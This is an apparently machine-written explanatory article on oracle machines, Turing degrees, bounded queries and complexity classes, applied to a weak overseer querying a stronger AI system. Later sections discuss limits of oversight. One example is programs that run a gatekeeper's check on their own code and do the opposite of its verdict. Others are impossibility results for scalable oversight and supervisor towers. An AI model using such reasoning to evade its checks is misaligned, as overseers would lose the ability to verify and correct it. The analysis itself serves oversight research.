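# Oracle machines as a model of a weak overseer querying a stronger AI system

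## Oracle machines, reductions and Turing degrees

An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can put questions to a black box, called an oracle, during a calculation and use the answers. The oracle answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step, and the theory assumes nothing about how it works. The British mathematician Alan Turing described such machines in 1939, and they became the standard tool for comparing problems that no computer can solve.

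Oracle machines also give a simple model of what a human overseer who cannot solve a problem alone gains by asking a stronger AI system. The model represents the overseer as an ordinary computing machine and the AI system as an oracle. In its original form, it assumes that every answer is right. Nobody can assume this of an AI system, but the exact definitions come from this perfect case.

### Turing's oracle

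Turing introduced oracle machines in about one page of a long paper, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Turing's paper studied what happens when one keeps extending such a system to cover what it missed. Partway through, he imagined having "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems". He did not describe this oracle any further, except to say that it "cannot be a machine".

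Turing used "number-theoretic theorem" more narrowly than the phrase suggests, to mean a claim that a certain simple kind of function is zero for infinitely many whole numbers. The class is still wide, and Turing showed that the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, can be put in this form.

Turing gave no reason for saying that the oracle cannot be a machine. Soare (2008) gives a likely one in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*. If the oracle were a machine, one could copy its rules into the program of the machine that queries it, which would then need no oracle.

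An ordinary Turing machine works on a tape of symbols and follows a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the reading head, the table specifies what to write, where to move and which state comes next. Turing added a special state, o, for which the table has no entry. When the machine enters o, the oracle receives the question written on the tape and returns only one bit, yes or no. The machine then enters state p for yes or state t for no and resumes following the table.

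For example, suppose the oracle answers questions of the form "does program p, started on number n, ever stop?", and the machine must determine whether p, started on n, stops with an even number as its result. Let p be the program that halves its number when it is even, triples it and adds one when it is odd, stops on reaching 1, and outputs how many moves that took. If n is 6, the machine writes down the pair (p, 6), enters its question state, and waits for the oracle's answer, which is yes. The machine then runs p itself, through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, gets the result 8, and accepts because 8 is even. If the answer had been no, the machine would have rejected without running p.

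In this example, the machine solved the task itself once the oracle had supplied the one fact it needed to run p without the risk of running forever. The machine could have run p without that fact, but if an arbitrary program has produced no result after a million moves, the machine has no basis for deciding whether to continue or stop.

M^A denotes machine M with oracle A, where A is the set of questions whose answer is yes. Textbooks differ on how the machine consults its oracle, and Soare prefers a second, read-only tape that already holds all the oracle's answers as an endless row of zeros and ones. According to Wikipedia's *Oracle machine*, the choice of design affects how long a machine takes but not what it can compute. On a read-only tape, the head must move about n squares to look up the answer about the number n. In a design with a question state, the machine instead writes n down,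 which takes only as many steps as n has digits, so this design is safer where time matters.

### The halting problem

A set of whole numbers is computable if some program, given any whole number, eventually stops and correctly reports whether the number belongs to the set. The set of primes is an example. Numbers can encode formulas, programs or texts, so a set can stand for any problem with yes-or-no answers. A problem is called decidable if its set is computable.

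The halting problem, the question the oracle answered in the example above, is not computable. To prove this, number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose a program H solves the problem, so that H(i, n) returns 1 if program i stops on input n and 0 if it runs forever. We can then use H to write a program G that computes H(x, x) on input x, stops if the result is 0, and loops forever if it is 1. G is a program, so it has a number j. Now suppose G runs on input j.

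- If G stops on j, then H(j, j) was 0, so program j does not stop on j. But program j is G.
- If G runs for ever on j, then H(j, j) was 1, so program j does stop on j. But program j is G.

Both cases end in contradiction, so H cannot exist. Logicians call the argument diagonal because it uses only the entries H(0, 0), H(1, 1), H(2, 2) and so on, which lie along the diagonal of the table of all programs and inputs.

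If a program stops, however, anyone can find that out by running it and waiting. This makes the halting problem semi-decidable, which means that some program stops on every input whose answer is yes and runs forever on the others. Equivalently, some program can list all the yes cases one after another, so logicians also call the set of yes cases computably enumerable.

The American logician Emil Post made these sets the centre of the subject in a lecture of 1944. His *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* proves that a set is computable exactly when one program can list its members and another can list its non-members. The less obvious direction is proved by running the two programs in alternation. Every number eventually appears in one of the lists, which shows whether it belongs to the set. It follows that no program can list the cases in which a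 program runs for ever. A completed computation is finite evidence that a program halts, but there is no general form of finite evidence that a program never will.

Post's own example was the problem of deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which David Hilbert had posed in 1900. One can list the solvable equations by trying ever larger numbers. Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970.

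### Reductions, degrees and the jump

A problem B is Turing reducible to a problem A if some oracle machine, given an oracle for A, halts on every input with the right answer for B. This can be true even when no program solves B. The even-result problem from the earlier example is Turing reducible to the halting problem by the procedure described there.

Many-one reducibility is stricter than Turing reducibility. B is many-one reducible to A if a program can turn every question about B into a single question about A that has the same answer. An overseer limited to this could only reword the question, pass it on and repeat the reply. A Turing reduction allows several questions, lets each depend on earlier answers, and allows any amount of computation between them. It also lets the machine reverse a reply, which alone allows reductions that many-one reducibility does not. With an oracle for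 halting, a machine can decide which programs never halt by asking whether each one halts and swapping yes for no. No many-one reduction can do this, because it would turn the list of halting cases into a way of listing the non-halting ones, which Post's theorem rules out. Hodes (1998), in *Turing reducibility and Turing degrees*, judges that most logicians probably regard Turing's relation as the most important of its kind.

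Post thought that every effective way of solving one problem with the help of another is a Turing reduction. He reasoned that solving B with A's help requires only answers to individual questions about A, and that only finitely many questions can be asked in a finite time. Soare calls Post's claim the Post–Turing thesis, and finds it surprising how little analysis it has received compared with the better-known Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that is intuitively computable. The model of oversight relies on both theses.

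Two problems have the same Turing degree if each is Turing reducible to the other, which makes them equally useful as oracles. A degree is the class of all problems equivalent in this way. For example, the halting problem and the even-result problem have the same degree. The example above reduces the even-result problem to the halting problem. To reduce the halting problem to the even-result problem, take any program p and input n, and write a new program that runs p on n and outputs 2 if p stops. The new program gives an even result exactly when p stops on n. The lowest degree, **0**, contains exactly the computable sets.

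There is no highest degree. For any oracle A, the halting problem for machines with oracle A is called the jump of A, written A′. The diagonal proof applies to it almost word for word. We number the oracle programs, suppose that one of them, using A, could tell which of them stop, and build the contrary program G, which now also has access to A. So no machine with oracle A can decide A′, although a machine with oracle A′ can decide A. In 1939 Turing used an argument of this kind to show that no machine with a given oracle can determine, for every machine with that oracle, whether it prints infinitely many figures.

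Repeating the jump gives an infinite sequence of degrees, **0**, **0**′, **0**″ and so on, each strictly above the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), the halting problem has degree **0**′, and the problem of whether a program stops on every input has degree **0**″. Turing's own oracle also has degree **0**″. His number-theoretic theorems are equivalent to statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", and "this program stops on every input" has the same form, since it means that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. The first oracle in the literature was therefore stronger than the halting oracle that most introductions use.

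Turing left the subject for wartime codebreaking, and by Soare's account the notion of solving one problem with an oracle for another lay dormant for five years until Post took it up, named it Turing reducibility and defined degrees of unsolvability. The ladder contains only a small part of these degrees. The halting problem is the hardest of the semi-decidable problems, and Post asked whether any other semi-decidable problem is strictly easier but still not computable. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found such problems in 1956 and 1957.

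They relied on an idea from a paper by Post and Stephen Kleene, published in 1954, the year Post died. A computation that stops has consulted only a finite part of its oracle, so it gives the same result with any other oracle that agrees on that part. Kleene and Post used this to build two sets, A and B, neither of which is Turing reducible to the other. They fixed the sets piece by piece. To prevent oracle program number e from deciding A with the help of B, they took a number x whose membership in A was still open and asked whether some finite continuation of B would make the program stop on x. If so, they adopted that continuation and gave x the status in A opposite to the program's output. If not, the program would never stop on x, so it would fail to decide A anyway. They then repeated the step with A and B swapped, and went on to program e + 1. Each step only requires knowing whether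 a search would succeed, so an oracle for the halting problem is enough to carry out the whole construction.

For every Turing degree except **0**, there is another that is neither above nor below it, and there are as many degrees as real numbers. The degrees therefore don't form a single scale on which one system is always stronger than another. Two oracles may each let an overseer answer questions that it couldn't answer with the other. An overseer with access to both can do whatever it could do with either one, and this combined access corresponds to the least degree at or above both oracles' degrees, which always exists.

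### Problems within a time limit

Turing degrees ignore time, so every computable oracle has degree **0**, however much work it would save. Soare's *Turing oracle machines, online computing, and three displacements in computability theory* (2009) argues that oracle machines matter more to the subject than plain Turing machines do. Soare treats a laptop connected to the web as an oracle machine whose oracle is too large or too inconvenient to copy into the laptop's program. The laptop gains a great deal from the web. Turing degrees can't measure this kind of gain, but complexity theory can, because it limits the time or memory a machine may use.

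The overseer's basic limit is polynomial time, the usual model of what a weak party can do. A program runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. For n = 100 and k = 3, that is a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A program that needs 2^n steps would run for about 40 trillion years on the same computer.

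Several classes also use the idea of a witness, a short piece of evidence that lets a weak machine check a "yes" answer quickly. If someone claims that a 300-digit number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, that divisor is a witness. It may be very hard to find, but checking it takes one division.

| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program decides them in polynomial time | Does this road map contain a route between these two towns? |
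| NP | Every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time | Can some choice of true and false for its variables make this logical formula true? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a witness | Is this logical formula true under every choice? |
| PSPACE | A program decides them with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time | Can the first player force a win in this game, if play ends after n moves? |
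| EXP | A program decides them in exponential time, about 2 to the power n^k | Does this program stop within t steps, with t written in ordinary digits? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a witness of up to exponential length that a program can check in exponential time | Can these types of tile cover an N-by-N floor with matching edges, with N written in digits? |
| R | Decidable: some program always stops with the right answer | Is this statement about the addition of whole numbers true? |
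| RE | Semi-decidable: some program stops on exactly the "yes" cases | Does this program ever stop? |

The classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP, R and RE form a chain in which each contains the one before, and coNP lies between P and PSPACE. The halting problem is in RE but not in R, and a time-bounded diagonal argument shows that EXP contains problems outside P. Whether P and NP differ remains open.

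P^A is the class of problems that an oracle machine can decide in polynomial time with oracle A. The oracle answers in a single step, but writing a query takes one step per symbol, so the machine can make only polynomially many queries, each of polynomial length. Let A be the NP problem in the table, which is to decide whether some choice makes a formula true. To decide whether a formula is true under every choice, the machine queries A on the formula's negation and reverses the answer. Every problem in NP or coNP translates into one of these two questions in polynomial time, so P^A contains both classes. NP^A, PSPACE^A and the rest are defined similarly.

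A result relativises if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable relativises, which is why every set has a strictly harder jump. Much of complexity theory also relativises. *Relativization of the theory of computational complexity* (Lynch, Meyer and Fischer, 1976) extends several of its general results to machines with oracles.

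In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. The first oracle is a hardest problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time machine that can consult it solves everything in PSPACE, and witnesses add nothing, because polynomial memory is enough to try them all in turn. The second oracle is a set of strings, B, and the problem is whether B contains any string of n bits. Such a string would be a witness, so the problem belongs to NP^B. But a polynomial-time machine can ask about only a tiny fraction of the 2^n possible strings. Baker, Gill and Solovay went through all such machines, chose a fresh and large n for each, and replied "no" to everything the machine asked about strings of that length. If the machine concluded that B had no such string, they put into B one it had not asked about; otherwise they left that length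 empty. Every machine therefore gives a wrong answer for some n, so the problem is not in P^B. Any proof that settles whether P equals NP must therefore use some fact about computation that fails for certain oracles.

An oracle's answers are correct by definition, but complexity theory has a separate model, the interactive proof, for a powerful party whose answers may be false. A verifier, which is a polynomial-time machine that can toss coins, exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited computing power and then accepts or rejects a statement. An honest prover must be able to get a true statement accepted with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may get a false one accepted with probability above 1/3. Suppose the statement is that two networks differ by more than the names of their nodes. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its nodes, sends the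 result to the prover and asks which network it came from. The prover can always tell if the statement is true. If it is false, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either network, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds is about one in a million. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or compare the networks itself. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, and this equality does not relativise.

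## What a perfectly reliable oracle would add

An overseer with a perfect oracle can build on each answer as it arrives, without having to guard against false answers like the verifier in an interactive proof. AI systems are programs, so none of them can be an oracle for the halting problem. The perfect case is still worth working out first, because any limit that appears there cannot come from errors or lies.

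An overseer with oracle A can decide exactly the problems that are Turing reducible to A. This follows from the definition of reducibility, and by the Post–Turing thesis no other effective way of using A would let the overseer decide more. Any two overseers who have the same oracle and can run any program can decide the same problems, though a slower overseer takes longer.

A halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, with a single question. The overseer would ask whether a program halts if it checks the even numbers in order and stops at the first exception. If the answer is yes, the overseer can run the program until it finds the exception. If the answer is no, the overseer knows that the conjecture is true but has no proof to show anyone who doubts the oracle.

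### Machines that share the oracle

No overseer with oracle A can decide the jump of A, which is the halting problem for machines that have oracle A. The proof is by diagonalization. If a procedure H could decide the jump, we could build a program G that runs H on G itself, uses A to answer H's queries, and then does the opposite of H's output. The proof assumes nothing about A, so replacing A with a better oracle doesn't remove the limit as long as G can consult the better one too.

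The proof fails when H may consult an oracle that G may not. If H uses A′, then G has to use A′ as well, so G is no longer one of the machines with oracle A that H was supposed to judge. An overseer who wants to predict every machine with oracle A therefore needs an oracle at least as powerful as A′, which those machines lack.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, analyzes such a case. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. One rule forbids a certain action, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. Another protects confidentiality by requiring the program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The third requires the program to eventually answer every request. Without an oracle, a gatekeeper can catch every program that opens the safe by running it, but can't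 identify every program that never opens it.

A halting oracle lets the gatekeeper decide whether a submitted program will ever open the safe. The gatekeeper writes a second program that runs the submitted one and stops if the safe opens, then asks the oracle whether this second program ever stops. The rule about requests is harder because there are infinitely many possible requests. The gatekeeper can ask whether the program answers each one in turn, and will eventually find any request that goes unanswered, but if the program answers them all, the questioning never ends. Confidentiality poses the same problem when the reports are endless, since the gatekeeper can compare them entry by entry and find any difference but can never finish confirming that there is none. For both of these rules, the gatekeeper can now confirm a violation but not compliance, as was true of the safe before it had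 an oracle. According to Pérez-Acle, deciding all three rules takes an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have a halting oracle, which is the next jump.

All this assumes that the submitted programs have no oracle. If they can consult the same one as the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper can no longer decide even the rule about the safe. A program can run the gatekeeper's whole procedure on its own text, open the safe if the verdict is "safe", and do nothing otherwise. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that refer to themselves in this way, and found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This finding is less reassuring for an AI system that has a reason to get past the check than for ordinary software.

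In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) applies the relativised theorem to scalable oversight, the family of methods for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors. Nayebi treats the transcripts that an oversight protocol produces as an oracle, considers agents that can query this oracle themselves, and concludes that no such protocol can certify for every agent that it will never do harm over an unlimited future. This conclusion depends on the shared access, because an overseer with a halting oracle could certify agents that had no oracle and would fail only with agents that had it too. Nayebi avoids the halting problem by checking only a fixed number of steps.

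Adding more supervisors doesn't remove the limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower in which a second AI system supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. To check everything the first might do, the second must be able to run any program, so checking the second poses the same problem, and nothing supervises the system at the top. The sequence of jumps follows the same pattern, since a machine with A′ can predict machines with A, but predicting machines with A′ takes A″. The tower argument applies to overseers who want a verdict on the full behaviour of arbitrary programs, but not to those content with a decidable part of that behaviour.

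### Oracles that cannot be ranked

A supervisor may need a stronger oracle than the system it oversees, but for many pairs of oracles, neither is stronger. The standard example is Kleene and Post's pair of sets, A and B, neither of which can be computed using the other as an oracle. A halting oracle is stronger than both because it is enough to construct them.

Friedberg and Muchnik made both sets semi-decidable. This is much harder because an ordinary program now has to list the members of A and B, and it cannot query an oracle about whether a search will succeed. Their construction acts on what has happened so far and redoes any work that later changes undo. To make program e fail to decide A, it picks a number x, leaves it out of A at first, and waits for program e, using the current version of B, to report that x is not in A. If that happens, the construction adds x to A and tries to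 keep unchanged the part of B that program e consulted.

A later step for another program may need to change that part of B, which would undo the work and force a restart with a new x. Friedberg and Muchnik therefore ranked the tasks and let each task disturb only those ranked below it. The first task is never disturbed, and it disturbs the second at most a few times. By the same reasoning, every task is disturbed only finitely often and eventually succeeds for good.

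Incomparability occurs even among semi-decidable problems, where every "yes" answer has finite evidence that can be checked.

Two incomparable oracles can also together solve a problem that neither can solve alone. The logician Gerald Sacks proved in 1963 that the set of halting programs can be split into two disjoint semi-decidable sets, neither of which is enough to solve the halting problem. An overseer with an oracle for each set can decide whether a program halts by asking both oracles about it. The program halts if either answers yes, and runs for ever if both answer no. An overseer with only one of the oracles would identify some of the halting programs but could not tell the rest from those that run for ever.

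An overseer with two perfectly reliable oracles may be unable to check one against the other. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* uses a 1972 theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, which provides two noncomputable sets such that any problem reducible to both is computable. Suppose an overseer had these sets as oracles and accepted a method of deciding a problem only if the method worked with each oracle alone. The only problems that passed would be those the overseer could have decided without any oracle. Each oracle lets the overseer decide problems it could not decide by itself, but none of those problems can be decided with the other oracle alone.

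### How many questions the overseer must ask

Turing reducibility allows any finite number of questions, but the number matters when each question uses resources. Richard Beigel, Louise Hay and James Owings discovered independently in the early 1980s that n questions to a halting oracle are enough to find out which of 2^n − 1 programs halt, so ten questions are enough for more than 1,000 programs.

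Suppose that, of seven programs, program 2 halts after 10 steps, program 5 after 400 steps and program 7 after a million steps, while the other four run forever. The overseer does not know this, and first wants to find how many of the programs halt, a number from 0 to 7. It can ask whether at least four halt, because that is the same as asking whether a single program halts, one that runs all seven in parallel and stops as soon as four of them have stopped. The oracle answers no. The overseer then asks whether at least two halt, and then whether at least three do. The oracle answers yes both times, so exactly three halt.

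The overseer now runs all seven programs in parallel. After a million steps three of them have stopped, and since the total is three, the other four never will. The oracle gave only a number between 0 and 7, but that was enough for the overseer to work out which of the 128 possible combinations of halting and not halting is the right one.

The method depends on every answer being right. The table shows what happens to the same seven programs when one answer is false and the overseer still follows the method.

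| Answers received | Count inferred | Result of running the programs |
|---|---|---|
| All true. At least 4? No. At least 2? Yes. At least 3? Yes. | 3 | Stops after programs 2, 5 and 7 have stopped, with the right verdict on all seven |
| First answer false. At least 4? Yes. At least 6? No. At least 5? No. | 4 | Waits for ever for a fourth program to stop |
| Third answer false. At least 4? No. At least 2? Yes. At least 3? No. | 2 | Stops after programs 2 and 5 have stopped, and reports wrongly that program 7 never will |

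If the count is too high, the overseer never reaches a verdict and never finds out why, because the missing program may just be slow. If the count is too low, the overseer reaches a false verdict with no sign that anything is wrong. It could discover the mistake by letting the programs run on, since program 7 does stop after a million steps, but the procedure gives it no reason to. The answers don't reveal the error either. Three yes-or-no answers form eight possible patterns, and each fits one of the eight possible counts, so a false answer never produces a contradiction. Systems that err or lie need methods of their own, but this weakness is already present in the method that asks a perfect oracle the fewest questions.

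A procedure that always stops, even on false answers, would save no questions for the seven programs. Gasarch shows that such a procedure needs n questions for n programs, whatever oracle it uses. If six questions were enough for seven programs, anyone could run the procedure without an oracle on all 64 patterns of six answers and list the resulting verdicts, which would be at most 64 of the 128 possible ones. One could then write seven programs that compute this list for their own case, pick the first verdict missing from it, and halt or loop so as to make that verdict true. This is possible because a program can be written to have access to its own text. The correct verdict for these programs would then be missing from the list, although the correct answers should have produced it. This argument doesn't apply to the three-question procedure only because some patterns of answers make that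 procedure run forever, so nobody can complete its list.

An overseer who needs a single yes-or-no verdict is better off. Any problem of that kind that n questions to a halting oracle can decide, n questions can also decide by a procedure that always stops, even if some answers are false, though a false answer can still make the verdict wrong. Suppose the overseer only wants to know whether an odd number of the seven programs halt. The provisional verdict starts as "even" and flips each time a program stops. The overseer can ask the halting oracle whether the verdict flips at least four times. Two more questions of this kind give the exact number of flips, and the overseer can work out the final verdict from that number without running anything further. Gasarch proves the general case in the same way, by counting how often a provisional verdict would change.

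Three questions are not enough to settle eight programs. The lecture slides *Bounded Queries in Recursion Theory* list three questions for four to seven programs, four for eight to fifteen, and five for sixteen. A more powerful oracle would not reduce these numbers. Beigel proved in his 1987 thesis that if n questions to any oracle can settle 2^n cases of a problem at once, then the problem is computable without an oracle.

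In the smallest case, one yes-or-no question to any oracle cannot settle whether each of two programs halts. Gasarch gives a short proof in *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory*. Suppose a procedure could do it. We could then run it twice on programs x and y without an oracle, pretending that the oracle's answer is yes in one run and no in the other. At least one run must stop with the correct result for both programs, but we don't know which one.

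- For every x there is some y for which both runs stop and agree about x. Since one of the runs is right, what they agree on is true. To decide whether x halts, search for such a y.
- For some particular x this never happens, whatever y is. Build the truth about this x, a single bit, into a new program. To decide whether any y halts, the new program makes both runs on x and y and waits for one that is right about x. The two runs never agree about x, so only one of them can be right about it, and that one is right about y as well.

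Either way, an ordinary program would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof assumes nothing about the oracle, because it replaces the oracle's answer with both possible answers.

A stronger AI system therefore does not always reduce the number of questions an overseer must ask. If the answers are yes or no, the minimum number of questions depends only on the problem, and wanting less information doesn't necessarily lower it. Martin Kummer proved in 1992 that if n questions to any oracle are enough to count how many of 2^n items belong to a set, the set is computable. The set of programs that halt is not computable, so three questions are not enough even to count how many of eight programs halt.

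It also matters whether the overseer can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. In the seven-program example, the second question depended on the first answer. If the overseer has to submit all its questions at once, even 999 questions to the halting oracle can't settle 1,000 programs. Fewer questions are enough if the oracle instead takes a list of programs and a position k, and reports the k-th binary digit of the number that halt. Three simultaneous questions then give the count for seven programs, which in the example is 011, or three. This oracle has the same Turing degree as the halting oracle, and Gasarch points out that such a set is useful because of how it stores its information, not because it has a higher degree. Similarly, an overseer could learn much more per question from one of two equally strong AI systems because of the kinds of questions that system lets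 it ask.

For every noncomputable oracle and every n, an overseer that wants more than a yes-or-no answer can compute some function with n + 1 questions that it cannot compute with n. If the overseer needs only a single yes-or-no verdict, extra questions may not help. For some sets B, an oracle that answers any logical combination of questions about B needs to be asked only once, because one suitably complicated question can replace any fixed number of simpler ones.

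### Complicated oracles that are no help

An oracle may have answers that no program could reproduce and still not help the overseer solve a given noncomputable problem. Suppose we set the oracle's answer to every possible question by tossing a fair coin, then keep the answers fixed. With probability one, the answers are noncomputable, because there are only countably many programs and each can match at most one infinite sequence of tosses. The oracle then contains an unlimited amount of information that the overseer could not have produced. Yet for any particular noncomputable problem, such as the halting problem, the probability that this oracle lets the overseer decide it is zero. In measure theory terms, the oracles that compute a given noncomputable set have measure zero.

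Bienvenu's *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory* credits this theorem both to Sacks, who published a proof in 1963, and to Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro. In their 1956 chapter, *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, the four asked whether a machine with a source of random digits can do anything that an ordinary machine cannot.

The proof works by majority vote. Suppose random oracles let the overseer decide some problem with probability above zero. There are only countably many oracle programs, so at least one of them must succeed with probability above zero. Its overall chance of success may be tiny, say one in a billion, but any set of oracles with positive probability fills almost all of some small region. So there is a finite opening sequence of coin tosses after which the program succeeds for more than two thirds of all continuations.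 *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs* (2018) uses the same two-thirds step for related kinds of computation.

An ordinary program with the opening sequence built in can now solve the problem. Given a question, it simulates the oracle program on longer and longer continuations of that sequence and tallies the answers, weighting each by its probability. It stops when one answer has more than half of the total weight. That answer is right, because the continuations on which the oracle program fails have less than a third of the weight. Some answer must eventually reach a majority, because every successful run stops after reading finitely many coin tosses. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) stresses that the proof depends on this last fact, which Kleene and Post also relied on. The problem is therefore computable, and the overseer could have solved it without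 the random oracle by simulating all the possible oracles itself.

Together with a simple counting argument, the theorem also shows that most pairs of oracles are incomparable. Only countably many problems are reducible to the halting problem, so a random oracle almost certainly isn't one of them. By the theorem, it almost certainly doesn't solve the halting problem either. A random oracle is therefore incomparable with the halting oracle with probability one, and the same holds for any other noncomputable oracle.

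The theorem concerns oracles chosen at random, whereas training selects AI systems for their answers to particular kinds of question. It therefore does not predict that AI systems will be useless to an overseer. It does show that an overseer's inability to predict or reproduce a system's complex answers is no evidence that those answers bear on the overseer's problem.

The result also covers only problems with one correct solution. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (Hölzl and Porter, 2019) explains that when any of a large number of solutions will do, random oracles can do things that no program can. For example, with probability as close to one as desired, a program can turn a random oracle into a function that no computable function bounds, although the function depends on the coin tosses. This extra power doesn't help an overseer who must reach the correct verdict on a given question,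 but it does help one who needs only a choice that no program could have anticipated, such as which parts of a system's work to inspect.

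## Replacing the noncomputable oracle with an AI system

No program can imitate the perfect oracles considered so far, but an AI system is a program. It consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and code that multiplies and adds them. An overseer could in principle copy both and do the arithmetic without an oracle. Every AI system therefore has degree **0**, like every other program, and an overseer who queries one can decide only problems that some ordinary program also decides.

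Most AI systems choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't change what an overseer can decide. If the overseer reaches the right verdict with probability two thirds on every question, an ordinary program can reach it too, by the same majority vote as for random oracles. Systems that search the web or read sensors also take in facts from outside, but only finitely many by any given moment, and a finite amount of information can't raise an oracle above degree **0**.

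### Finite sets of tasks

Turing degrees would be a poor guide even if an AI system could be a halting oracle, because a computation that halts uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers, and someone could have written those into the machine beforehand. Suppose an overseer will judge a million cases in total and asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions about each. The answers fill a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A machine that stores them in a table would reach the same verdicts without an oracle.

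Nobody could compile the lookup table without knowing the cases and the answers in advance. This difficulty does not matter in computability theory, which concerns only whether a suitable machine exists. Such a machine exists for any finite set of tasks, so Turing degrees can separate oracles only by how they perform on infinitely many questions.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies the same reasoning to Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a computer or a person and tries to tell which it is. If conversations have a maximum length, a finite table could store a good next reply for every possible partial conversation. Aaronson concludes that computability theory gives no fundamental reason why a computer couldn't pass the test. However, the table would be too large to use, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the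 conversation. A table with one entry for every string of 200 characters from a 30-letter alphabet would need about 10^295 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

### Measuring the gain by cost

A computable oracle can greatly help an overseer whose computing time is limited. Suppose oracle A decides whether a given program stops within t steps, where t is written in digits. A is computable, but if t has 100 digits, running the program for t steps would take impractically long. An overseer with access to A only has to write down the question. Because this problem is EXP-complete, P^A contains all of EXP. EXP contains problems outside P, so a polynomial-time overseer can provably solve more problems with A than without it.

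Real AI systems answer much faster than this oracle could if it were an ordinary program, and P^A doesn't capture what they add. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) assumes that a deployed language model's computing time grows almost in proportion to the combined length of the question and the answer. If A runs in polynomial time, P^A equals P, because the overseer could run A itself and still finish in polynomial time. But a polynomial-time computation can still be too long for the overseer to do in practice. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, which would take a person doing one operation a second more than 6,000 years. The overseer also benefits from the training that produced the weights, without having to repeat it.

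Like degrees, complexity classes describe infinite families of questions, which is a weakness because a lookup table can answer any finite set quickly. Aaronson acknowledges this tension and replies that he is interested in whether the resources required grow polynomially or exponentially as conversations get longer. For an overseer with a fixed budget, a count of queries, steps or hours is a more direct measure. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the measure is the number of bits a human judge has to inspect, because human time is among the most expensive resources in oversight.

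Results that relativise hold for computable oracles too, so they still apply when the oracle is an AI system. One of them is the diagonal argument with a time limit. If a gatekeeper with oracle A may take n² steps to predict what a program will do, a program with the same oracle and n³ steps has enough time to run the gatekeeper and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A gatekeeper with more time than the programs it judges can avoid this limit by running them, although that would not solve the original halting problem. But an overseer weaker than the system it oversees has less time, so the limit applies to it.

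The method that uses the fewest queries to a halting oracle no longer works when the overseer has limited computing time. Three answers were enough to determine which of seven programs halt only because the overseer could then run the programs for as long as they took. If three of the programs halt but only two do so within a limit of 1,000 steps, the overseer would know that one more halts but not which of the remaining five it is.

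### Answers that vary and cost money

A classical oracle gives one fixed answer to each query. Wang's model replaces that answer with a probability distribution over responses. The same query can therefore get different answers on different calls. Two wordings of the same question can also get different answers, because the model treats them as separate queries. Errors may be correlated across calls, in which case asking ten times is much less useful than consulting ten independent advisers.

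Wang measures cost in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, and prices the tokens sent separately from those received. In one of Wang's examples, an application makes a million calls a day, each with 500 tokens of input at $0.003 per thousand and 200 tokens of output at $0.012 per thousand. The questions cost $1,500 a day and the answers cost $2,400, although the answers are shorter. The ratio of the two prices can determine which of two tasks is cheaper. Suppose one task takes 1,000 tokens of questions and 100 of answers, and another takes 200 and 300. The second is cheaper when both kinds of token cost the same, but more expensive when an answer token costs more than four times as much as a question token. Token prices do not affect how Turing reducibility orders problems.

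The token complexity of a task is the lowest expected cost of reaching a given average score on it. This definition requires a function that scores the final output, and scoring is the hard part for an overseer. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (2026) derives bounds on the number of queries for oracles of this kind, and the bounds that use a score function assume the score is computed without error. The bounds also apply only to one fixed family of response distributions. A new prompt or a model update changes the oracle, so a guarantee derived before the change may no longer hold.

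### Who plays the oracle

All these measures keep the AI system in the role of the oracle. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used this arrangement in 2020 to compare proposals for training AI systems under human supervision. He modeled the human as a polynomial-time machine, which can solve exactly the problems in P, and let it query the system during training. He asked which problems the trained system would answer correctly if it were optimal for its training objective, however much computing power that took. Depending on the proposal, the answer ranges from the problems in P to every decidable problem. The analysis gives the human a reason to trust an optimal system but no way to check that the system is optimal.

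P is also a rough stand-in for what people can do. Sorting is in P, but nobody could sort a billion names by hand. Deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true is among the hardest problems in NP, yet anyone can do it for four variables by trying all 16 choices.

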